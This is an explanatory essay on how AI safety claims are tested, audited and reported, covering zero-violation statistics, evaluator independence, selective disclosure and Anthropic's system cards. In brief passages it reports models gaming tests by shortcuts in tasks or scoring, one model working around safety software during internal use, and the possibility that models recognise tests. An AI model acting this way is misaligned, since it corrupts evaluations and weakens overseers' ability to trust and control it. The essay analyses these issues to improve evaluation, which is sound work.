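# What developer-run tests and independent audits can show about an AI system's safety

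## Safety claims and who controls the test

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models and offer them to others. Before releasing a model, they usually test whether it can do dangerous things, such as help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it does things they forbid. They report some of the results in a system card, a document they publish with the model. Outside organisations also test some models, mostly by arrangement with the developer. Customers, insurers and lawmakers rely on the results when deciding how far to trust a system.

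Few laws yet govern how AI systems are tested or audited for safety. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) list the American ones as of October 2026 in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly outside audits starting in 2028. California now lets evaluators earn an official designation but does not require any developer to hire a designated evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues write that, for now, developers largely decide what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public learns. The same score can mean quite different things depending on those decisions.

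### The parts of a safety claim

A safety claim is a statement that a given system, under stated conditions, never or rarely does a given harmful thing. Suppose a software company sells online shops a customer-support agent, an AI system that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The company reports "no violations in 1,000 attempts". A shop needs to know five more things before it can make much use of that claim.

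A shop buying an AI product needs to know which version was tested. If the company ran the test in January and replaced the underlying model in March, the result describes a product the shop can no longer buy. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and uses that the evaluators examined, and that an updated model needs to be examined again. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting the models and the software around them.

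A safety claim also depends on who was writing to the agent, which tools it had, and which safeguards were on. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) borrows the aerospace term "operational envelope" for the bounded conditions under which a system is claimed to perform acceptably. Under that method, evaluators declare the envelope before testing starts. A company that defines it afterwards can include only the conditions in which its system did well.

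The conditions include the test set-up, which is the software, tools, safeguards and settings with which testers run a model, and which can change the result substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top budget. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have underestimated what the model could do, and if the capability is dangerous, the model would have seemed safer than it was.

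A violation is an action or output that breaks the rule set for the system, so the shop also needs to know the rule, including whether it covers a refund without a receipt or a promised refund that the agent never issues. Someone also has to apply the rule to each case, and their judgement can change the reported result. OpenAI gives an example from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR first estimated about 13 hours for the model GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its passes through shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring, and without those passes the estimate for the same model fell to about 6 hours.

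Exposure is the amount of testing or use in which violations could have occurred. Here it is 1,000 attempts, but that could be 1,000 people trying once each, or 20 messages sent 50 times each, or one stubborn fraudster who kept at it all week. These are different tests. (Even in the best of them, zero violations is compatible with a true rate above zero.)

Last, the shop needs a baseline from the same tasks for comparison. If the agent also had no violations with its safeguards switched off, the attempts were too weak to show whether the safeguards work. If human staff granted 30 wrongful refunds when they answered the same messages, zero is a good result by comparison.

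With the gaps filled, the claim might read as follows. Version 4.2 of the agent, with a refund limit of £50 and its message filter on, issued no refund against the shop's written policy in 1,000 conversations, 25 with each of forty paid testers. With the filter off, the same testers obtained 120 wrongful refunds in another 1,000 conversations. This claim is much narrower than the company's announcement, and it doesn't support using version 4.3 or allowing refunds of £500. But a shop can check whether it applies to its own circumstances, which it could not do with the announcement.

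### Four kinds of test

Somebody chose each of those details, and the four main kinds of test differ in who did the choosing.

A self-run test is one the developer designs, runs, scores and reports. In a sponsored challenge, outsiders try to win prizes by making a system fail, under rules set by the developer or by paying sponsors. In an independent evaluation, a body that the developer does not control designs and scores the test. In an audit, outsiders use non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. This access lets them examine matters that no test of a model covers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine information security, how a company makes its safety decisions, and AI systems that the company uses only in-house.

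Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. This method can be part of any of the four, so a reader who is told only that a model "underwent red-teaming" cannot tell who was in charge.

The table gives the usual arrangement for each kind, though individual cases vary. The audit column describes audits as Brundage and colleagues propose them, and most outside assessors get less than that today.

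| Who decides | Self-run test | Sponsored challenge | Independent evaluation | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which version | Developer | Developer or sponsor | Developer supplies it; evaluator can ask for others | Auditor, within the agreed scope |
| Which tasks | Developer | Sponsor sets the goals; entrants choose their approach | Evaluator | Auditor, guided by the standard |
| Which safeguards are on | Developer | Developer or sponsor | Developer, often at the evaluator's request | Auditor, who can check internal records |
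| Who scores | Developer | Judges working under the sponsor's rules | Evaluator | Auditor |
| When testing stops | Developer | Sponsor, through a deadline or prize limit | Contract, often tied to the release date | Agreed plan, which the auditor can adjust as issues emerge |
| What appears in public | Developer | Sponsor | Evaluator, often after the developer's review | Auditor and company publish a summary; the board gets the full report |

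The last two rows are easy to overlook, but the right to stop testing and the right to publish matter about as much as the right to score. The support agent's maker could test it, find violations, patch it, and test again, stopping at the first clean run of 1,000. Or it could run five sets of 1,000 under slightly different settings and publish only the cleanest. Every published number would be true, but the published results would not be typical of all the results, a distortion called a selection effect. A reader who sees only the published run cannot detect this.

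### Independence comes in degrees

An evaluator described as "independent" may be only partly so. It can choose its own methods but still depend on the developer for nearly everything else.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the resources needed to run it. Design covers what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. Resources include computing power, funding and access to the model. Under the paper's full definition of independent evaluation, evaluators must be free to use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence, able to run and repeat the tests, and able to keep doing so over time.

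An institute can help design a safety test without leading the testing, as Kenya's AI Safety Institute did in a 2025 joint exercise between national institutes. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. They also studied twelve African evaluation projects, in which teams that controlled the design but not the resources never achieved more than partial independence.

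Well-funded evaluators have the same trouble in milder form. Several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary list of minimum conditions for outside evaluations, such as access, computing power, time and freedom over methods. The AI Evaluator Forum published it, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, among the forum's founding members. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to five days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of the work to fit and, to its credit, disclosed the shortened time itself.

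Money can also give developers influence over their assessors. METR says in one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies and keeps control of its methods. But it uses their products without paying for all the computing power, and NPR quotes its admission that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors and says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that payment never depends on the result. That rules out the crudest kind of influence, but an assessor still has an interest in getting the next contract.

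It is even harder to keep evaluators' staff separate from developers' staff. METR also disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company employees, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company staff. This may be hard to fix, since people who understand these systems well have often worked with others who build them. Kalkar and colleagues worry less about favours than about shared assumptions, because evaluators who move in the same circles as developers may have the same ideas about which risks matter and so look in the same places.

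The right to publish may be the most important of these freedoms for a reader, who cannot see what an evaluator was prevented from publishing. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government proposal, would have evaluators publish as much as they can by default, with enough detail for others to judge the work and, where feasible, repeat it. By contrast, OpenAI's published contract excerpts require assessors to get its written approval before publishing. Even if a developer uses such a clause only to protect secrets and correct errors, as OpenAI says it does, outsiders cannot tell how many reports were never published.

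A dependent evaluator's findings still have value, and limits on access and time mostly weaken the reassuring ones. If SecureBio finds a serious problem in four days, the problem is real, but if it finds nothing, the short time is a good reason to doubt that there was nothing to find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore suggests that evaluators settle their access rights before a review begins, which makes it harder for a developer to narrow them once something worrying turns up.

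### Checking the work or testing the claim again

An outsider with good access and full freedom to publish still has to decide how to check a developer's claim. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes two options in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). An assessor can confirm the developer's work ("confirmation") or test the same claim by a different method ("robustness").

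Confirmation works within the developer's framework and takes three forms. An outsider can rerun the developer's tests (replication), examine whether the tests measure what they should (methodology review), or follow the reasoning from the results to the decision to release (holistic review). For the support agent, replication means resending the same 1,000 messages, which might reveal that a bug made the scoring script miss every refund issued after midnight. In a methodology review, the reviewer might point out that real fraudsters attach forged receipts and that none of the test messages included one. In a holistic review, the reviewer might accept both the test and the score but still object to the step from "no wrongful refunds" to "safe to connect to the payroll system".

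Each form of assessment has limits. According to the Frontier Model Forum, replication may need a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which outsiders often struggle to get, and even then a model's outputs vary from run to run. A methodology review cannot catch mistakes that arise only when somebody runs the test. Holistic reviewers rely on documents that describe how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it works in practice.

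All three also test only what the developer chose to test. If all 1,000 messages were in English, an exact replication will reproduce the clean result without showing how the agent behaves in Polish. An outsider can address this by using a different method, ignoring the 1,000 messages and trying to get wrongful refunds in its own way, with its own scoring. If it also fails to get any, the two results support each other far more strongly than two runs of one test would. But a disagreement is harder to interpret. If the outsider does find violations, the cause may be a real weakness, a different set-up or a stricter rule, and telling them apart requires the kind of detail that the five parts of a claim supply. Outside methods also vary in quality, as the Frontier Model Forum points out.

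Sometimes it is only practical for outsiders to confirm a developer's tests, not repeat them. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and alter, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model through further training. OpenAI ran that training itself and asked outsiders to review the methods and results over several weeks. It said that few organisations outside the major AI companies had the equipment and skills to repeat the experiments. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected others. The review is useful evidence that the method was sound, but it is not a second measurement.

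The Forum lists a third function, supplementation, in which outside experts contribute their knowledge to the developer's own testing. A biologist who helps OpenAI write better questions improves the test, but OpenAI still runs it.

### The case for each side

Developers have advantages in testing their own systems. They know how they trained the model and where it has failed before, and they can examine its inner workings without asking permission. They can also test during training and retest the day after a fix, whereas outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, as an employee of the nonprofit Palisade Research told NPR. Developers also have a good reason to keep some test details confidential, since a detailed account of how a safeguard fails, or of which step in making a biological weapon a model might help with, could help people who want to cause harm.

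NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from an agency of the US Commerce Department, adds that companies' internal evaluations were then more mature than outside ones. It also says that a company may examine itself less thoroughly if it expects to publish the results. Two trade associations, one for software firms and one for insurers, had made this argument to the agency. Software firms have an obvious interest in making it, but it is believable. A rule forcing developers to publish every internal test might therefore lead them to test less thoroughly and find fewer problems.

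The argument for outside checks starts with the fact that a developer loses money if it judges its own model too dangerous to release. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this puts on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. They also expect groupthink in close-knit teams, where people keep their doubts to themselves. An outsider who works with several companies can compare them, which no developer can do alone. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations that would benefit from more auditing, so they are not disinterested either.

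However, some evidence comes from a company whose systems were tested. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits testing by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with concrete improvements to those systems. A company has little reason to falsely report that outsiders found weaknesses in its products.

Brundage and colleagues observe that companies have access to their own systems but lack credibility, while the outsiders who could test them more credibly often lack access. How much this matters depends on the result. If the support agent's maker reports that it gave away 40 wrongful refunds in 1,000 attempts, a shop can largely accept the reported failures, since the company gains nothing by making them up. If the maker reports no wrongful refunds, someone outside the company needs to check the result.

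## What a count of violations can prove

Suppose an outsider confirms that the support agent handled 1,000 attempts without issuing a wrongful refund and that its maker hid nothing. The true rate of wrongful refunds could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the agent breaks its rule in any one attempt. The chance of n clean attempts in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, the chance of 1,000 clean attempts in a row would be about 1 in 23,000. If p were 0.1%, it would be 37%. Such a run therefore nearly rules out a rate of 1%, but it is weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

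Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the violation rate that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time. That means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so after n attempts with no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 1,000 clean attempts, the bound is 0.3%. An agent with that violation rate would issue about 3,000 wrongful refunds a year if it handled a million conversations.

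The 95% means that someone who applies the rule to many systems will set the bound too low at most about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this agent's violation rate is below 0.3%, which would also depend on what people knew about the agent before the test.

One violation changes the upper bound less than one might expect. The bound is about 0.47% with one violation in 1,000 attempts and about 0.63% with two. A system with no violations and a system with one may well be equally safe.

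Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this as a regulatory requirement. An AI developer could easily print the same bound beside any result with no violations.

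The upper bound is not a best guess, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds to be conservative can backfire when they feed into later calculations. For example, a shop might know that its human staff wrongly refund 0.2% of requests. If it compares that figure with the agent's upper bound of 0.3%, it will keep the staff, although the agent may well be better. The paper recommends combining the test data with everything else the analyst knows, which is sensible when that knowledge is reliable. But in a published safety claim, most of that knowledge comes from the developer, so an outside reader may still prefer the plain bound.

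### What the rule assumes

The formula multiplies the same chance by itself n times. According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, this requires independent events with only two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Tests of AI systems often don't meet these conditions.

If a company sends 20 messages 50 times each, and the agent always responds to a given message in the same way, the 49 extra copies of each message add nothing. The company has really run 20 trials, and the upper bound for 20 clean trials is 14%, not 0.3%. The same problem can arise with testers. If 40 people make 25 attempts each, but success depends mostly on who is trying, the sample is closer to 40 than to 1,000. Even if all 40 fail, perhaps 7% of similar people could still succeed.

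The attempts also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. If the 1,000 messages came from polite customers, the 0.3% bound applies only to messages from polite customers.

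Attackers break both assumptions. A fraudster who gets a refusal changes the next message in response, so the attempts are not independent and the chance of success does not stay constant. Suppose each new message has a 0.5% chance of working, and a message that has worked once always works again. Over 200 attempts, a fraudster who sends a new message every time gets one wrongful refund on average, while one who repeats the first message that works gets about 74. If fraudsters share that message, the losses grow even faster.

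No formula corrects for this, because the chance of success depends on the attackers' skill and patience as well as on the agent. But testers can let attackers adapt during the test, as entrants do in prize competitions, and report how long the attackers had and how many succeeded. The results apply to attackers with roughly the same skill and time.

### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts is likely to succeed eventually by repeating them. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of failing 200 times in a row is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance of succeeding at least once is about 63%. A developer can therefore truthfully report that its safeguards stop 99.5% of attempts even though most people who try 200 times get through.

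The support agent's clean record does not rule out something similar. At the upper bound of 0.3% per attempt, a fraudster with 200 tries would have a 45% chance of getting at least one wrongful refund. For that chance to be 1%, the rate per attempt would have to be about 0.005%. By the rule of three, the company would need about 60,000 clean attempts to support a claim that the rate is that low.

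This calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. If an agent always treats a message the same way, a customer who resends it 200 times is no more likely to succeed than one who sends it once. A rate per attempt is therefore not enough to estimate how many determined attackers will succeed. To estimate that, a developer also has to count attackers and report what share of them got through at least once, and after how many tries.

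### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures, such as fatal car crashes, have to be much rarer than a wrongful refund. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the formula above, with miles in place of attempts, and finds that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. When the paper was published, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

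Perfect driving is the best case. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet that does have accidents would need to drive for researchers to estimate its accident rate to within 20%, or to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers.

| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
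| The failure rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 51 million miles |
| 20% better than humans, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 65 million miles |

Crashes are far more common than deaths, so developers can measure the crash rate with a feasible amount of driving. Measuring safety takes more miles as the cars become safer. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test drives alone cannot establish the death rate before cars go on sale, and they suggest adding simulations, other kinds of testing and limited pilot schemes.

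Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about software more than twenty years earlier. They argue that an observer who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. Similarly, after 1,000 conversations without a violation, an observer who knows nothing else about the system should give only even odds that the next 1,000 will also have none. Civil aircraft are required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine, before giving even odds of another billion. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years of flying.

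Other evidence can strengthen the case, such as a developer's good record with similar products or a mathematical proof about part of the design. But Littlewood and Strigini expect only modest gains from combining different kinds of evidence. They calculate that an observer who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will typically run for a million hours without failing must already be almost certain of this before the test begins. Most of the observer's confidence would then come from that prior belief, and anyone claiming that the system is safe would need to justify the belief separately.

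AI tests are much cheaper than test drives, and a developer can run millions of them automatically. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument and accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They still thought its basic message was valid, because the doubt shifts to whether the software that runs and scores the tests can be trusted. If a scoring program misses half of all violations, the true upper bound is twice the one given by the rule of three. If it cannot recognise one kind of violation, no number of tests can limit how common that kind might be. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever they report none.

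Engineers can also avoid depending on extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines, under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, if the shop's payment system enforces the £50 refund limit whatever the agent requests, the shop needs much less evidence about the agent itself.

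### Comparing with a baseline

A precise violation rate still cannot show whether a safeguard or a new version improved anything unless it is compared with the rate without that change. Suppose version 4.2 of the agent has a violation rate of 1%. The update helped if version 4.1 had a rate of 3% on the same messages, but did harm if that rate was 0.3%.

Even a small test with no violations can be informative if there is a baseline to compare it with. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* gives the example of a drug trial with no adverse events in the treated group and a moderate number in the control group, which is clear evidence that the treatment protects people. The same reasoning applies to the worked claim, where testers got no wrongful refunds in 1,000 conversations with the support agent's filter on and 120 in another 1,000 with it off. If the filter made no difference,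 each violation would have been equally likely to occur in either half of the test, and the chance of all 120 occurring in the unfiltered half would be 1 in 2^120, which is practically zero.

If only two violations had occurred, both with the filter off, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 4. With five, it would be 1 in 32. So a clean run is poor evidence for a safeguard unless the unprotected system fails at least a handful of times on the same tasks.

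This kind of check can show that many apparent absences are unsupported. A recent cancer study, *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel*, looked for fragments of genetic material that occur in liver tumours but not in normal tissue. A fragment that is rare even in tumours will probably be missing from a small set of normal samples whether or not it occurs in normal tissue. Under one of the study's criteria, the check reduced the number of candidate fragments with a supported absence from 981 to 8.

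The baseline has to come from the same tasks, scored by the same rule, at about the same time. If a developer writes new test messages between two tests and reports that violations fell from 5% to 1%, the new messages may be easier. Human baselines also change. Kalra and Paddock note that the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that only matched the 1994 rate would have been much less safe than human drivers in 2013.

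### Publishing the best of ten

These calculations all assume that readers see every result. Suppose a developer's model has a true violation rate of 5%, and the developer runs ten tests of 100 prompts each. The tests will average five violations, but some will produce more and others fewer by chance. The lowest of the ten results is typically 2%. There is about a 72% chance that it will be 2% or less, and about a 6% chance that at least one test will find no violations.

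If the developer publishes only the lowest of ten test results, readers will probably think the model commits violations less than half as often as it does. The developer may honestly believe that the other nine tests had flaws, since people tend to look harder for mistakes in results they dislike.

Adding an error margin does not solve the problem. A 95% upper bound should fall below the true rate at most one time in twenty, but if the developer calculates it from the lowest of ten results, it falls below the true rate almost one time in three. A reader who knows about all ten tests can allow for this. A single test of 100 prompts with no violations supports an upper bound of about 3%, but if it was the best of ten, the bound should be about 5%. If the developer publishes all ten results, readers can pool them into one test of 1,000 prompts, which will usually give a result close to the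 true 5%.

### How to read silence

Buyers might protect themselves by assuming the worst about whatever a seller leaves out. Two economists made this argument in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. In Milgrom's version, a salesman can conceal what he knows about a product but cannot lie about it. If buyers can tell when he is withholding something, they will assume it is very unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything.

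Five hypothetical vendors have agents with violation rates of 0%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, and buyers know that all five have tested their agents. If every vendor stays silent, buyers expect each agent to have the average rate, 4%, so the vendors with 0% and 2% gain by publishing. The silent vendors now average 6%, which gives the vendor with 4% a reason to publish. The remaining two average 7%, so the vendor with 6% publishes too. Only the worst vendor is still silent, and buyers can infer that its rate is the highest. Economists call this process unravelling.

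Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered theories of why managers nevertheless withhold such information. One reason is that outsiders may not know whether the firm has any information to disclose. If we add five more vendors who never tested their agents, and whose true rates also average 4%, the vendors with 0%, 2% and 4% still publish. The silent group now includes the untested vendors, so its average is only about 4.9%. The vendors with 6% and 8% do better by staying silent, because buyers cannot distinguish them from vendors who have no results.

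Anyone reading about an AI developer's own tests is in a similar position, because outsiders rarely know which tests the developer ran. A developer that ran ten tests can present three as if they were all it had, like the trader in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), who can pretend to have a shorter trading history than he has. Inconclusive tests also make bad results easier to hide. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller stays silent about a bad result, and buyers cannot tell whether the test went badly or gave no clear answer.

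Disclosure costs also weaken the argument. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes in its review of this research that unravelling is incomplete when publishing is costly. Some AI test results carry such a cost because they could help attackers. A reader should therefore treat silence as mildly bad news at most, unless there is independent evidence that the developer ran the test.

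### Plans, logs and stopping rules

Pre-registration provides that evidence. Before testing starts, the developer files a public plan stating the version, the tasks, the scoring rule and the number of attempts. If no result follows, outsiders know that something is missing, and Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies again. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, supports this with a model in which firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information. The model is about company shares, so it only indirectly supports registering AI tests. A register works only if developers cannot run a test privately first and register it once they know how it will turn out.

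A full log lists every attempt and every run, including those the developer abandoned. If the developer reported only the best of ten runs, a reader can find the other nine in the log. A reader can also check whether 1,000 attempts were really 20 messages sent repeatedly, and whether anyone changed the scoring rule halfway through. When the details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show the log to an auditor and publish only the number of runs and their totals.

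A stopping rule fixed in advance prevents a developer from ending the test at the first clean run. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.3% has only a 5% chance of a clean run of 1,000 trials, but over 14 such runs it is more likely than not to have at least one. If the developer patches the agent between runs, the last run may be clean because the patch worked or by chance. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can also introduce a new fault, and that only a long period without failures afterwards gives confidence in it. The count should therefore restart at zero after each patch, and the earlier runs should stay in the log.

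These measures ensure a complete record but not a realistic test. A developer could register 1,000 polite messages in advance, log every reply and stop on schedule, and a shop would still learn very little about how the agent handles fraudsters.

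## Developers' own tests and what they publish

Outsiders usually see a developer's system card, not its full log of tests, and cards vary in detail. In his review *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's, which can run to more than 200 pages. The extra detail makes it easier to trace a result from the test to the published summary and to see where the developer could have selected what to report.

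### How a result reaches the public

A developer first has to decide which harms to test for. Anthropic takes the most serious ones from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets thresholds for catastrophic risks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers these and six other areas, including hacking, harmful requests and alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend). Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. In an earlier risk report, it wrote that its system cards analyse "some dimensions of risk", so a card may omit a harm because nobody tested for it.

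The tests also change from card to card. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* discusses five hacking tests from Anthropic's July card. One of them, CyScenarioBench, simulates multi-stage attacks, and he thought the model did poorly on it. The September card for Fable and Mythos 5.1 lists the other four but not CyScenarioBench. Anthropic may have had a good reason to drop it, but readers can no longer use it to see whether newer models are better at such attacks.

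Next, the testers choose which version of the model to test. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training and keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. Testers need a version with few safeguards to learn the worst a model can do, and Fable to learn what most customers will encounter. A developer could make a model look safer by switching between versions without telling readers, so it matters that Anthropic states which version it used.

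Results also depend on how hard the testers try to get good work out of the model, as the larger token budget in the UK institute's cybersecurity test showed. Anthropic attributed Opus 5's weaknesses in biology to pointless checking of its own work and a tendency to overcomplicate tasks. Mowshowitz was unconvinced and suspected that the testers had set the model's effort level too high. He argued that no smart user would let the model waste eight hours of a $10,000 study without stepping in.

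Developers also have to interpret the scores. In a test of covert influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be too easy to distinguish between strong models, and because its targets were simulated people. The concern about simulated people is fair, but it would apply equally to a reassuring score, and readers cannot know whether Anthropic would have called such a score inconclusive too.

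Most people who look at a system card will read only the summary, which can leave out how many responses a rate is based on. In the summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes worked around safety software during internal use, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses the company monitored, but does not give the number of responses. If there were 10 million, that would mean fewer than 1,000 cases.

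Developers can also make mistakes at this stage, and readers know about the two described here only because Anthropic published corrections. The summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave the alignment risk as "low" where the full text had "very low". The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a more substantial correction. After publishing the card, the company found that the model had solved some test problems in unintended ways, and it revised a reported score. But it rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent set-up, so the scores for other set-ups may contain the same error.

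### What the Claude Opus 5.5 card contains

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day it released the model. The summary often puts test results and the company's judgements about them in the same paragraph. The table separates them for three of the most serious risks.

| Risk | What Anthropic measured | What Anthropic judged | Outside testing mentioned |
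|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Results only modestly different from those of Mythos 5.1 | Treated as able to help make known weapons, but not novel ones | None |
| Speeding up AI research | Ability at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1; no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI | Far from able to replace the company's researchers | Findings "consistent" with the judgement |
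| Hacking | Scores equal to or above those of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every reported test | No sign that it can develop novel ways to attack | None |

Some of the measurements are unflattering. When Anthropic tested the model on coding and computer use without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison. It also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, begins its safety summary with a record score on an automated audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. A customer who reads only the announcement will get a more favorable impression of the model's safety than one who reads the card's summary.

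Other measurements are hard to use without more detail. Anthropic writes that the model matches or exceeds two earlier ones on all the hacking tests "we report in this system card", which doesn't cover any tests the company ran but did not report. Anthropic also says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a very serious way round the safeguards. The summary leaves out how many people looked for one and for how long, so readers can't tell how much this finding should reassure them.

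The judgements depend on more than test scores. Mowshowitz complained of the Opus 5 card that models had already reached the ceiling of the relevant tests for AI research, leaving Anthropic to go on "vibes". That is a little harsh, since the company also tracks the pace of its own research, but its staff still have to use a lot of judgement in interpreting such measures.

The scores and the judgement diverge most clearly on alignment. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported no new alignment concerns, and the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low". Opus 5.5 then got the best audit score of any model so far, but Anthropic rated the risk one step higher, at "low", because it had become less certain after incidents involving its models in hacking tests. Anthropic was probably right to give those incidents more weight than the audit, but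 a reader who had only the audit scores would have expected the rating to improve.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the reasoning behind the rating. It divides the argument into eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The argument is based partly on experience with earlier models. Anthropic also lists ways the argument might fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This detail is more useful than the word "low" because critics can challenge a particular claim and see what depends on it.

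The announcement names two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design. METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days, without payment, and used five tasks to study whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR states that it did not aim to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds and did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's phrase about "consistent" findings is compatible with METR's account, but it covers only the question about AI research, so it does not amount to outside approval of the whole card.

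### Surveys of published results

One company's cards cannot show how developers in general report their tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice to decide what a good report should contain, and interviewed 12 people who run or use evaluations. They then built software that collects results from public sources, matches different names for the same model or test, and records who reported each result and which details are missing. Matching is important because short labels can be misleading. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5's score of 99.4% on "MATH" was for one part of one version of that benchmark.

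To repeat a test, an outsider needs to know at least the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and the maximum length of an answer. At least one necessary setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. No entry for an AI agent included the test's plan or limits. No benchmark had a link to a pre-registered plan, which readers could have used to spot missing tests.

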